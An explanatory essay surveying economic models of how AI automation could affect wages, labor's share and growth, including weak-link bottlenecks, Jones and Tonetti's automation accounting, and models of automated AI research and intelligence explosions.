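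Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labor's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain between 10^15 and 10^18. Even at the lowest estimate for the brain, 3.6 billion workers have about 3,600 times the computing capacity of all the computers. If the computers' capacity doubled every year, it would match the workers' after about 12 years, or about 22 at the highest estimate. Workers could still receive up to half of all income at that point. So labor's share falls towards zero only in the long run, and on these numbers the fall would probably not be complete by 2035.

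Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn more after AGI than in an economy with no compute. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and live as before. This finding is compatible with the collapse in wages in Korinek and Suh's model, where the wage after full automation is exactly what people would earn if machines did nothing. Workers today earn far more than that because machines already do much of the work and make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

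Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make the same criticism of Restrepo's comparison, that it doesn't show workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that owners of AI could become powerful enough to stop workers from being paid what their work is worth. Restrepo notes that the argument for a zone without AI fails if its residents have to compete with the AI economy for land and other scarce resources.

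How smoothly wages adjust depends on whether compute or software limits automation. If the software is ready but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and the software arrives in bursts, firms automate tasks as soon as the software can do them. Workers take a sudden pay cut when the last of their tasks that AI couldn't do is automated, while those whose tasks AI still can't do may earn a large premium for a time.

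In the long run, output grows as fast as compute. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year. If compute kept growing at that pace, output would also grow by 29% a year once AI did all the bottleneck work, even if millions of people still worked in hotels and theaters.

Thompson and colleagues object that he takes the growth of compute as given. Improvements in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% a year in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The kinds of chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If chips stop getting cheaper, spending will have to rise in proportion to compute, and automating the most demanding tasks may not pay for a long time.

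They also doubt that compute can replace people in every task. Spectators watch athletes because the athletes are human, for example, so no amount of computation would replace them. But they think this hardly affects his conclusion about growth, because AI only needs to do enough tasks for output to keep rising.

### What if physical work stays human?

Physical work is a more serious problem for this model than sport, because people can't live on an ever-growing supply of software. Restrepo counts energy along with compute and assumes that AI can control whatever machinery a task needs. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions that assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often harder for machines than mathematics or logic.

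Bara splits work into cognitive and physical parts and assumes that machines can never do some essential physical tasks. If half of all spending goes on physical work and the elasticity of substitution between the two parts is one, workers' share of national income stays at half permanently instead of falling to zero.

The result depends on the assumption that machines can never do some tasks. In his numerical example, physical tasks need ten million times as much compute as cognitive ones, but that amount is still finite. Machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and labor's share falls to zero. The dates themselves mean little because the example has only about half a million workers, but the gap between them illustrates how long a difference in difficulty could delay full automation.

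A permanent physical bottleneck doesn't guarantee slow growth in his model either. With his figures, compute grows by about 22% a year and output grows at about half that rate, even if the number of workers and their productivity never change. But if the elasticity were below one, output would eventually level off, as it did on the hospital ward.

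## How much do the slowest tasks hold back the whole economy?

In Bara's example, output eventually levels off if machines never take over physical work and the elasticity of substitution is below one. Before then, the economy could grow a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the elasticity, how much work stays slow, and whether people who lose other tasks can help with the slow work.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a historical reason to think slow tasks could hold back growth. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to choose which problem the computer works on.

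The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* partly inspired the idea of weak links, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The shuttle exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and it would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect.

### When some tasks become free

On the hospital ward with an elasticity of one half, output was

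1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ paperwork + 0.5 ÷ care)

If AI makes paperwork unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output doubles. Jones and Tonetti derive a general version of this result. With e as the elasticity, they write

output^((e − 1)/e) = term for tasks that become free + term for all other tasks

At the start, each term's share of the total equals the share of GDP spent on those tasks. When e is below one, the exponent is negative, so a term gets smaller as the quantity of its tasks grows. With unlimited quantities it disappears. If the free tasks used to make up a share s of GDP, then 1 − s of the original total is left, and solving for output gives

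output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(e ÷ (1 − e))

This formula assumes that nothing else changes, so everyone working on the other tasks carries on as before. The first three columns of results below use it. The last column shows what happens if the tasks use only labor and the people who did the free tasks move to the others.

| Elasticity | 2% of GDP becomes free | A third becomes free | Half becomes free | Half becomes free and workers move |
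|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 1.08 times | 5.1 times | 16 times | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times | 512 times | 1,024 times |

Jones often uses the example of software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, unlimited free software would raise output by 2%. With the elasticity of 0.3 that he and Tonetti assume elsewhere, the gain is less than 1%. At an elasticity of one or more, free software alone would make output infinite, which they take as a sign that the true value is below one.

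The example shows what an unlimited supply of today's software would be worth. Most AI forecasts are instead about software that learns to do tasks people do now, so Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, which they put at half of labor income, or a third of GDP. Making it free would raise output by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, though they give 18%, apparently because of rounding. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* gives the same 19% for automating half of the economy's inputs, which would require an elasticity of 0.2.

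Davidson, by contrast, calculated that unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP about fourfold. If cognitive labor accounts for a third of GDP, the formula gives this result only if the elasticity is about 0.77. People could agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still disagree this widely about growth.

Weak links also make some harms worse. If bedside care on the ward fell by 90%, output would fall by 82% at an elasticity of one half, compared with 68% at an elasticity of one. Jones worries that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. AI might then cause serious harm by disrupting a single essential task, well before most tasks have improved enough for its benefits to arrive.

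### When workers move to the remaining tasks

People whose work is automated usually move to other work. If half of the ward's staff did paperwork and they all switch to patient care, the amount of care doubles, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold.

In general, the remaining tasks get 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many workers. If those tasks need only labor and anyone can do them, their output rises by the same factor, and the formula becomes

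output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − e))

The new exponent is larger by one. This barely affects how soon output takes off at high elasticities, but matters a lot at low ones. For output to rise tenfold at an elasticity of 0.2, 99.99% of the economy has to become free if no workers change tasks, but only 84% if they all do. At an elasticity of 0.5, the figures are 90% and 68%. How easily workers can change tasks may therefore matter as much as the elasticity.

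Some of the large numbers from takeoff modelers depend on the same assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold rise in output from automating 90% of tasks by assuming that all workers move to the other 10%. If nobody moved, output would rise tenfold.

The real effect probably lies between the two formulas, because the remaining tasks also need equipment and buildings. Suppose that cognitive work, physical work and capital each account for a third of GDP, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. If cognitive work becomes free and its workers switch to physical work, output rises by about 48%, compared with 19% if they stay idle. Output would rise by less than 48% if the workers who switch are less productive than those already doing physical work. Retraining an accountant as an electrician, for example, would take years, and some people would never be good at their new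 work.

People can also shift their time within a job. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, the quality of a worker's output is the product of the quality of each task. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well, so labor income can rise while automation is partial. A firm can also profit from automating several tasks together even when automating one alone wouldn't be profitable.

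Radiologists may be an example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, and argues that this is because their job includes much more than reading scans. He expects Uber drivers to do worse, because AI can take over their whole job.

### Baumol's cost disease

When some kinds of work become steadily more productive and others don't, the others become relatively more expensive, an effect called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet still needs four players and about as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to rise when factory workers become more productive, because otherwise fewer people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with factory goods.

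Suppose that paperwork on our ward gets 10% more productive every year, bedside care never improves, and staff can do either. The elasticity is again one half.

| Year | Growth of the ward's output | Share of staff at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 50% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 72% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 92% |

Paperwork improves as fast in year 50 as it did at the start, but by then hardly anyone spends time on it. The ward's output could keep growing at its original rate only if some bedside tasks started improving too.

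Aghion, Jones and Jones combined automation and Baumol's cost disease in one growth model in 2019. They wanted to know how AI, as the latest form of automation, could fit with the steady growth and stable capital share of most of the twentieth century. In their model, automation gives capital more tasks, but the tasks that machines already do get cheaper and take a smaller share of spending. These two effects can roughly cancel out, so capital's share of income need not rise steadily towards 100% as machines take over more tasks.

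Aghion and colleagues found that, as in Korinek and Suh's model, growth can stay steady while machines take over almost all tasks, as long as they take over the same fraction of people's remaining tasks each year. On this view, it isn't surprising that a century of automation hasn't sped up growth. But they also found that growth could become explosive if AI automated all production and all research.

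In their model, the pace of automation is an outside input, and neither machines nor people get better at a given task. Jones and Tonetti drop both assumptions and try to measure how much automation has contributed in practice.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, and firms assign each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. They use US productivity data for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017.

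Those data don't show when machines took over particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to judge this, but relied on ChatGPT instead. They asked it only about tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today, such as installing windshields in cars. They warned in their January 2026 draft that relying on ChatGPT was the main weakness in their results.

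This method leaves out tasks that have appeared or vanished since 1950, so it misses part of what changed. Jones and Tonetti treat progress as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for instance, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. They explain that adding tasks is awkward in a model with weak links, because each new essential task can also hold output back.

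Their main accounting equation is

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

For the private business sector, the baseline is −0.1% a year, capital's average share is 0.35, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying capital's share by that gap and adding the baseline gives about 1.2% a year, the actual rate of TFP growth since 1950. The product of the share and the gap accounts for slightly more than all of that growth, because the baseline is negative.

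Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that spending on them shrank. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%, and improvements in machines would have stopped adding to growth. They estimate that the economy would have lost at least 87% of its total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

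| Sector | Year in which automation stops | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

The 87% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If automation happened at half the pace given by ChatGPT, machines improved only slightly faster than people, and the loss calculated by this method must be less than 4%.

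Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines would have improved just as fast if firms couldn't have put them to new uses, although they accept that research would probably have shifted. Their exercise is more useful for explaining why better machines alone aren't enough than for measuring how much growth automation caused. Any estimate of automation's contribution also depends on whether it includes machines' later improvement, since switching from a person to a machine adds nothing by itself. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the contribution at around half.

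Their accounts also cast doubt on the software example, which leaves out the movement of workers to tasks that machines haven't taken over. Machines took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, which let people concentrate on the rest. At an elasticity of 0.3, this shift raised the effectiveness of labor by 2.4% a year, which more than accounts for the total increase of 2.3% they find.

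### An explosion that takes decades

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research, which improves machines and is itself gradually automated. Their slow scenario continues the pattern of the whole private business sector since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In their fast scenario, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

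In the slow scenario of the March 2026 draft, growth rises gradually to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. In the fast scenario, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) lowered the elasticity in *Past Automation and Future AI* from 0.5 in slides from early January to 0.3 by March. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* reports that a later draft uses 0.2 and has growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the fast scenario. Slides that Jones presented on 1 May 2026 also give 13%. Growth in the slow scenario hardly changes, from 2.5% in the March draft to 2.6%.

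A lower elasticity should slow growth, so the increase from 10% to 13% must come from other changes to the model. The revisions haven't changed the broad conclusion that an explosion would take decades, but the growth rate for any particular year could easily change again.

The fast scenario also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual rate. That didn't happen, so the scenario's dates are better read as counting the years after machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers.

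Jones and Tonetti give three possible endings for each scenario. Machines may eventually do every task, they may never do a small fraction of tasks, or the share done by people may shrink forever without reaching zero. In the slow scenario, growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same under all three endings. Tasks that machines can never do only have a noticeable effect on growth when the economy gets close to automating everything else.

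Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably keep for several decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

But output could rise a long way first. People do about 19% of tasks now. If that fell to 5%, machines could do unlimited amounts of everything else, and all workers moved to the remaining tasks, the model's formulas imply that output per person would rise to about eight and a half times its current level. That is growth of 4.4% a year if the change takes 50 years, and more than 15% a year if it takes 15. Tasks that always need people would limit output, but that limit may be too high to slow growth much over the next decade. Growth is slow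 in the 50-year scenario because machines take so long to take over the other 14% of tasks.

### How well do economists know the elasticity?

The gains depend heavily on the elasticity between tasks, so measuring it directly would be useful. Jones and Tonetti instead choose a value using studies of a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labor.

| Study, as cited by Jones and Tonetti | Elasticity between capital and labor |
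|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues (2022), a review of many estimates | 0.3 on average |
| Young (2025) | about 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval (2021) | 0.5 to 0.7 |

They argue that these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms can use more of them in the tasks they already do, and also give them new tasks. Measured substitution between capital and labor includes both responses, while the elasticity between tasks includes only the first.

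This reasoning is a problem for *GATE*, whose default elasticity of 0.61 also comes from studies of capital and labor. If the tasks that make up half of GDP became free and no workers moved to other tasks, output would rise by 35% at an elasticity of 0.3 but almost triple at 0.61.

Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, people would have spent a larger share of their money on computing as it got cheaper.

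This suggests that the elasticity is below one, but gives little indication of how far below. If the price of computing has halved every two and a half years, it has fallen about a thousandfold since 2000. If the elasticity were 0.3 and computers had done the same tasks throughout, their share of income would have fallen to about 0.03%. The actual decline would fit an elasticity of about 0.95 under the same assumption, but it's more likely that computers took over many new tasks, which kept their share up. In that case, the share reflects both the elasticity and the pace of automation, and we can't estimate either from it without a separate measure of the other.

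Using any single elasticity is also a problem, because the studies measure how firms respond to ordinary changes in wages and prices, while the formula applies the same elasticity to a case nobody has observed, in which half of the economy's tasks become free. A value between 0.2 and 0.7 seems reasonable given the evidence, but the gains at the two ends of that range are very different.

### Could weak links give way sooner?

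*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously economists take weak links. Its figures come from the January draft, in which output is only 4% above trend by 2040, but the objections to the approach don't depend on the draft.

One objection is that people will direct innovation toward the tasks that hold output back. As everything else gets cheaper, the slow tasks take up more of total spending, so anyone who speeds them up can make a lot of money. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task, and researchers don't concentrate on the most valuable tasks.

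However, firms have had these incentives to automate the most expensive work since 1950, and the measured pace of automation already includes their efforts. Jones and Tonetti find that this pace has been fairly stable and has slowed slightly since 2000. Jones also mentions self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 US government competition, despite the enormous market for them. AI could make such efforts more productive, but how much depends partly on bottlenecks within research.

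Another objection is that AI should count as extra workers rather than as a better tool for certain tasks. If AI systems that are no better than people become as numerous as people in every task, and buildings and equipment keep pace, output doubles whatever the elasticity. In the ward example, perfect, unlimited AI for half of the work also doubles output if nobody changes tasks. AI that is no better than people but can do every task may therefore be worth more than far better AI that can do only half of the work.

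Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't rule this out, because in the model a machine that can do a task fully replaces the worker at that task. The disagreement is about whether AI will soon be able to do the hard tasks, and at what price. For physical work, that also depends on robots.

The elasticity could also change. People can reorganize work so that it needs less of whatever is scarce, as when a bank moves its customers online and needs fewer branches. Over 20 years, such changes could make tasks easier to substitute for one another than the short-run evidence suggests. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for capital and labor come from decades when firms were already reorganizing around computers, so there is no strong reason to expect a much higher value. But none of the evidence comes from a period when machines could learn almost any office job.

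The most important objection comes from *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, which argues that weak links stop mattering once AI can do everything, because none of them is then human labor. This is right, and Jones and Tonetti agree. Growth explodes in their own model when machines take over the last tasks. The paper also argues that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity of substitution between tasks. That is harder to accept, because Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast scenarios use the same elasticity and differ mainly in how quickly machines improve.

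Even if humans were no longer a weak link, others would remain. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources, and that organizations and politics may also be slow to change. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* accepts that energy and similar constraints will limit growth after 2030, but its forecast of 30% growth by 2040 would require energy supplies and mines to expand far faster than they do now.

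The blog post also argues that tasks such as dementia care and sports could stay human without slowing growth, because industrial expansion doesn't need them. This is close to Restrepo's idea of supplementary work. Jones and Tonetti's model rules this out by assuming that every task is essential, which is probably too strict for sports. Care is a harder case, because people may want to spend more of their income on it as they get richer, and GDP measures what people buy as well as what factories can produce. If families spent most of their money on human carers, total output could grow slowly while the output of robots and computers doubled every year.

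## Does automating research make growth keep accelerating?

Research has slow tasks too, but unlike nursing or farming, it produces technology that can speed up later research. Automating research could therefore make growth accelerate year after year instead of rising once. This happens only if better technology increases research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

### The idea production function

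Economists usually describe research with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

new ideas per year = research effort^L × stock of ideas^P

The stock of ideas stands for the level of technology. L measures how much extra researchers help, and is normally below one because some of them duplicate each other's work. At L = 0.8, twice as many researchers produce 74% more new ideas a year. P measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. At P = 0.4, doubling the stock of ideas leads to 32% more new ideas a year.

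The growth rate is the flow divided by the stock:

growth of technology = research effort^L ÷ stock of ideas^(1 − P)

Suppose technology doubles while the number of researchers stays the same. With these values, researchers produce new ideas 32% faster, but the stock of ideas is twice as large, so technology's growth rate falls by about a third. Keeping the growth rate steady takes 68% more researchers each time technology doubles.

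A country can increase its number of researchers for a while by moving people into research from other jobs. In the long run, though, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population. If both grow by 1% a year, technology in this example grows by 1.3% a year. If the population stops growing, technological progress gradually slows towards zero.

AI changes where the researchers come from. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step that modelers usually take:

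AI researchers = computing power × efficiency of the AI

Suppose AI does all the research, and "technology" in the formula means AI's efficiency. Doubling the technology now doubles the number of researchers that the same computers can run. Steady growth needs only 68% more, so growth speeds up. Putting AI researchers into the formula gives

growth of technology = a constant × stock of ideas^(L + P − 1)

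Growth therefore accelerates if L + P is greater than one and slows if the sum is less than one. The table compares the two cases. In both, AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, and technology starts growing at 20% a year, compounded continuously.

| Technology (start = 1) | L + P = 0.8: years to get there | Growth by then | L + P = 1.2: years to get there | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
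| 2 | 3.7 | 17% | 3.2 | 23% |
| 16 | 19 | 11% | 11 | 35% |
| about 1,000 | 75 | 5% | 19 | 80% |
| about 1 million | 375 | 1.3% | 23 | 320% |

The two cases look similar for the first few years, then diverge. With L + P at 1.2, the model reaches a singularity in year 25.

Technology here means efficiency, so the formula describes a growing number of equally able researchers. Ord points out that this is an explosion in labor, not intelligence. He regards the formula as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

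### How much harder ideas get

Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared technological progress with research effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s.

The ratio L ÷ (1 − P) summarizes such evidence. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the ratio is above one, which is true exactly when L + P is above one, automated research on fixed computers would keep accelerating.

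For the US economy as a whole, the study implies a value of about 0.3, since doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only about 25%. At that rate, doubling technology takes almost nine times as many researchers. AI that becomes twice as efficient supplies only twice as many, so the feedback would fade.

Chips look very different on the same measure. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or some 20 times in four decades, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with nearly five doublings of transistor counts. That puts returns in the chip industry far above the threshold, even though it is the best illustration of how ideas get harder to find.

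Both sides can therefore use the study. It explains why growth has only held steady as the number of researchers has kept rising, which is a good reason to doubt that more research effort means faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use its pessimistic estimate for the whole economy, but growth in their model still accelerates because extra output also pays for more machines and more AI researchers.

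Whether there is an explosion in AI alone depends on the returns to research on AI software. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects the published estimates of these returns and adds his own estimate of the returns for AI's efficiency on research tasks it can already do.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | Range |
|---|---|---|
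| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI on research tasks, his own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but only the range for language models is entirely above one. The estimates come from years when AI companies were multiplying both their computing power and their staff. If the extra computing power caused some of the progress, the estimates overstate what more researchers would achieve with the same computers.

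### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model from one kind of research to a network of sectors. Research or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more AI, and better AI helps engineers design the next chips.

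Suppose 1% more research effort eventually makes software 0.7% more efficient and chips 0.5% more efficient. Neither sector could keep accelerating alone, because its improvement would add less research effort than the 1% that produced it. But AI researchers run on both software and chips, so together the two improvements add about 1.2% more research effort, and each round of progress is bigger than the last.

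Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. They add an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the combined strength of the two loops overcomes diminishing returns to ideas. To check this, they look at how strongly each kind of technology or capital speeds up the growth of every other. These effects form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue measures how much they together amplify an improvement. Growth accelerates if that eigenvalue is greater than one.

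Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this theory to derive a simpler condition for AI. They add up the strength of three loops, and progress keeps accelerating if the total is greater than one:

- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, which make AI more capable.
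- More capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power for research on algorithms.

The loop through training compute and data could be enough by itself, even if AI never improved an algorithm.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The 5% can matter because the feedback loops add up, so a software loop slightly too weak to keep growth accelerating on its own needs only a small contribution from the other sectors.

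The six years start when AI does all software research, so the result isn't a forecast for 2032. Opinions differ about when AI might reach that point. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a 20% chance, and experienced forecasters an 8% chance, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

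The length of the countdown also depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. In the one-sector model,

years to singularity = 1 ÷ (starting growth × (L + P − 1))

If software efficiency triples every year, the formula puts the singularity about six years away when L + P is 1.15 and 18 years away when it is 1.05, with no singularity at 1 or below. The formula is much simpler than the network simulation, but any such model is sensitive in this way near the threshold, and the estimates in the table above are too imprecise to distinguish 1.15 from 1.05, or even from 0.9.

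Research has weak links too. Even if AI writes code very quickly, people still have to choose which experiments to run if AI can't. The tasks left to people limit how much research gets done, but that limit rises as AI takes over more of them. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. This is an important extension of the work of Aghion, Jones and Jones, who emphasized full automation, but it makes the result depend on how fast automation will advance, which forecasters already dispute.

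### Can researchers make up for scarce computing power?

AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers. If a million of them shared today's chips, many might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for an explosion changes with the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power for research. It assumes that AI can fully replace human researchers and that computing power stays fixed.

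| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | L + P greater than one |
| Exactly one | P + L × researchers' weight in research greater than one |
| Below one | P greater than one |

The last condition is much harder to meet. If P were greater than one, a constant number of human researchers could already have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

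They estimated the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If a company responds by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other. In their basic model the elasticity is 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible.

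Their other model accounts for the growing size of AI systems. An idea that works on a small system may fail on a large one, so researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. These experiments got more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because AI models grew faster than chip prices fell. With this model, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

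The two answers come from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model, and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio was constant, but both elasticities could be badly off if it changed over the decade, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

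The pessimistic model's premise seems sound, since researchers need to know whether a method works at full size. But the data are too weak to choose between the models, and forecasts should not rely heavily on either elasticity.

Scarce computing power could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Tadepalli cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who account for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of AI training between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training, leaving a gain of only about 2.6-fold at any scale. If future algorithms are similar, even brilliant AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips might invent methods that help only after someone builds much bigger computers.

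Growth could still explode if output is used to buy more computers. The explosion would be slower than one driven by software alone, because the world would also have to build chip factories and power plants.

### How many researchers can work at once?

The formula also assumes that a big enough research team can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues this is implausible. Twice as many factories can make twice as much of the same product, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing.

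He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in the next ten minutes. The engineers have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and start again, and some of these steps must happen in order. The same is true of AI research. Part of every training run has to wait for earlier calculations, and a million AI researchers need ways to share results and avoid repeating each other's work.

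Trammell calls the tools that let more researchers work usefully at once "parallelization technology". Simulators that let engineers test many designs together are one example, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents is another. What happens after research is automated depends on how quickly these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual explosion happens.
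- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Strong past returns to research therefore aren't enough to predict an explosion. They come from a period when, in Trammell's view, researchers were usually scarcer than ways to use them. AI could reverse this. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Copies of an AI system can share code and results without years of training, so switching to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work usefully at once, though there would still be a limit. Hardly anyone has studied this question, so he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI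 agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

Ord raises the related problem that AI has to train or modify its successor before the successor can contribute. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't get shorter than three months, at most 24 generations fit into six years. Each could be a bigger improvement than the last, but the total improvement would still be finite.

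He also shows that growth can be superexponential without ever reaching a singularity. In one example, the growth rate itself rises exponentially forever, so technology passes any exponential path but remains finite at every date. Growth of 30% doesn't require a singularity, so his argument is a stronger objection to dates like "within six years" than to explosive growth.

### Are today's loops strong enough?

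Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop between AI and its algorithms as it works now. They multiply three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per point of AI capability × points gained from better algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of two numbers is greater than one. The first is the returns to research, or how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The second is how many times research effort doubles when effective compute doubles. Estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which puts the returns at about one. For the loop to sustain itself, doubling effective compute must therefore also double research effort. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, so each point must raise research effort by roughly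 15%. Anthropic would need about that large a gain from moving its researchers from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

Hardly anyone has measured how much AI actually raises researchers' productivity. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Studies had found no clear benefit in early 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points means productivity rose about 9% per point, from which Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

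They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's own work, while research needs computing power too. One estimate they cite suggests that researchers account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If so, a fourfold gain in productivity adds only about 3% to total research effort per point.

However, productivity may now be rising faster than its average over the 16 points. If productivity rose by a third over the first eight points and tripled over the next eight, it would now be rising by about 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had increased a hundredfold in six months.

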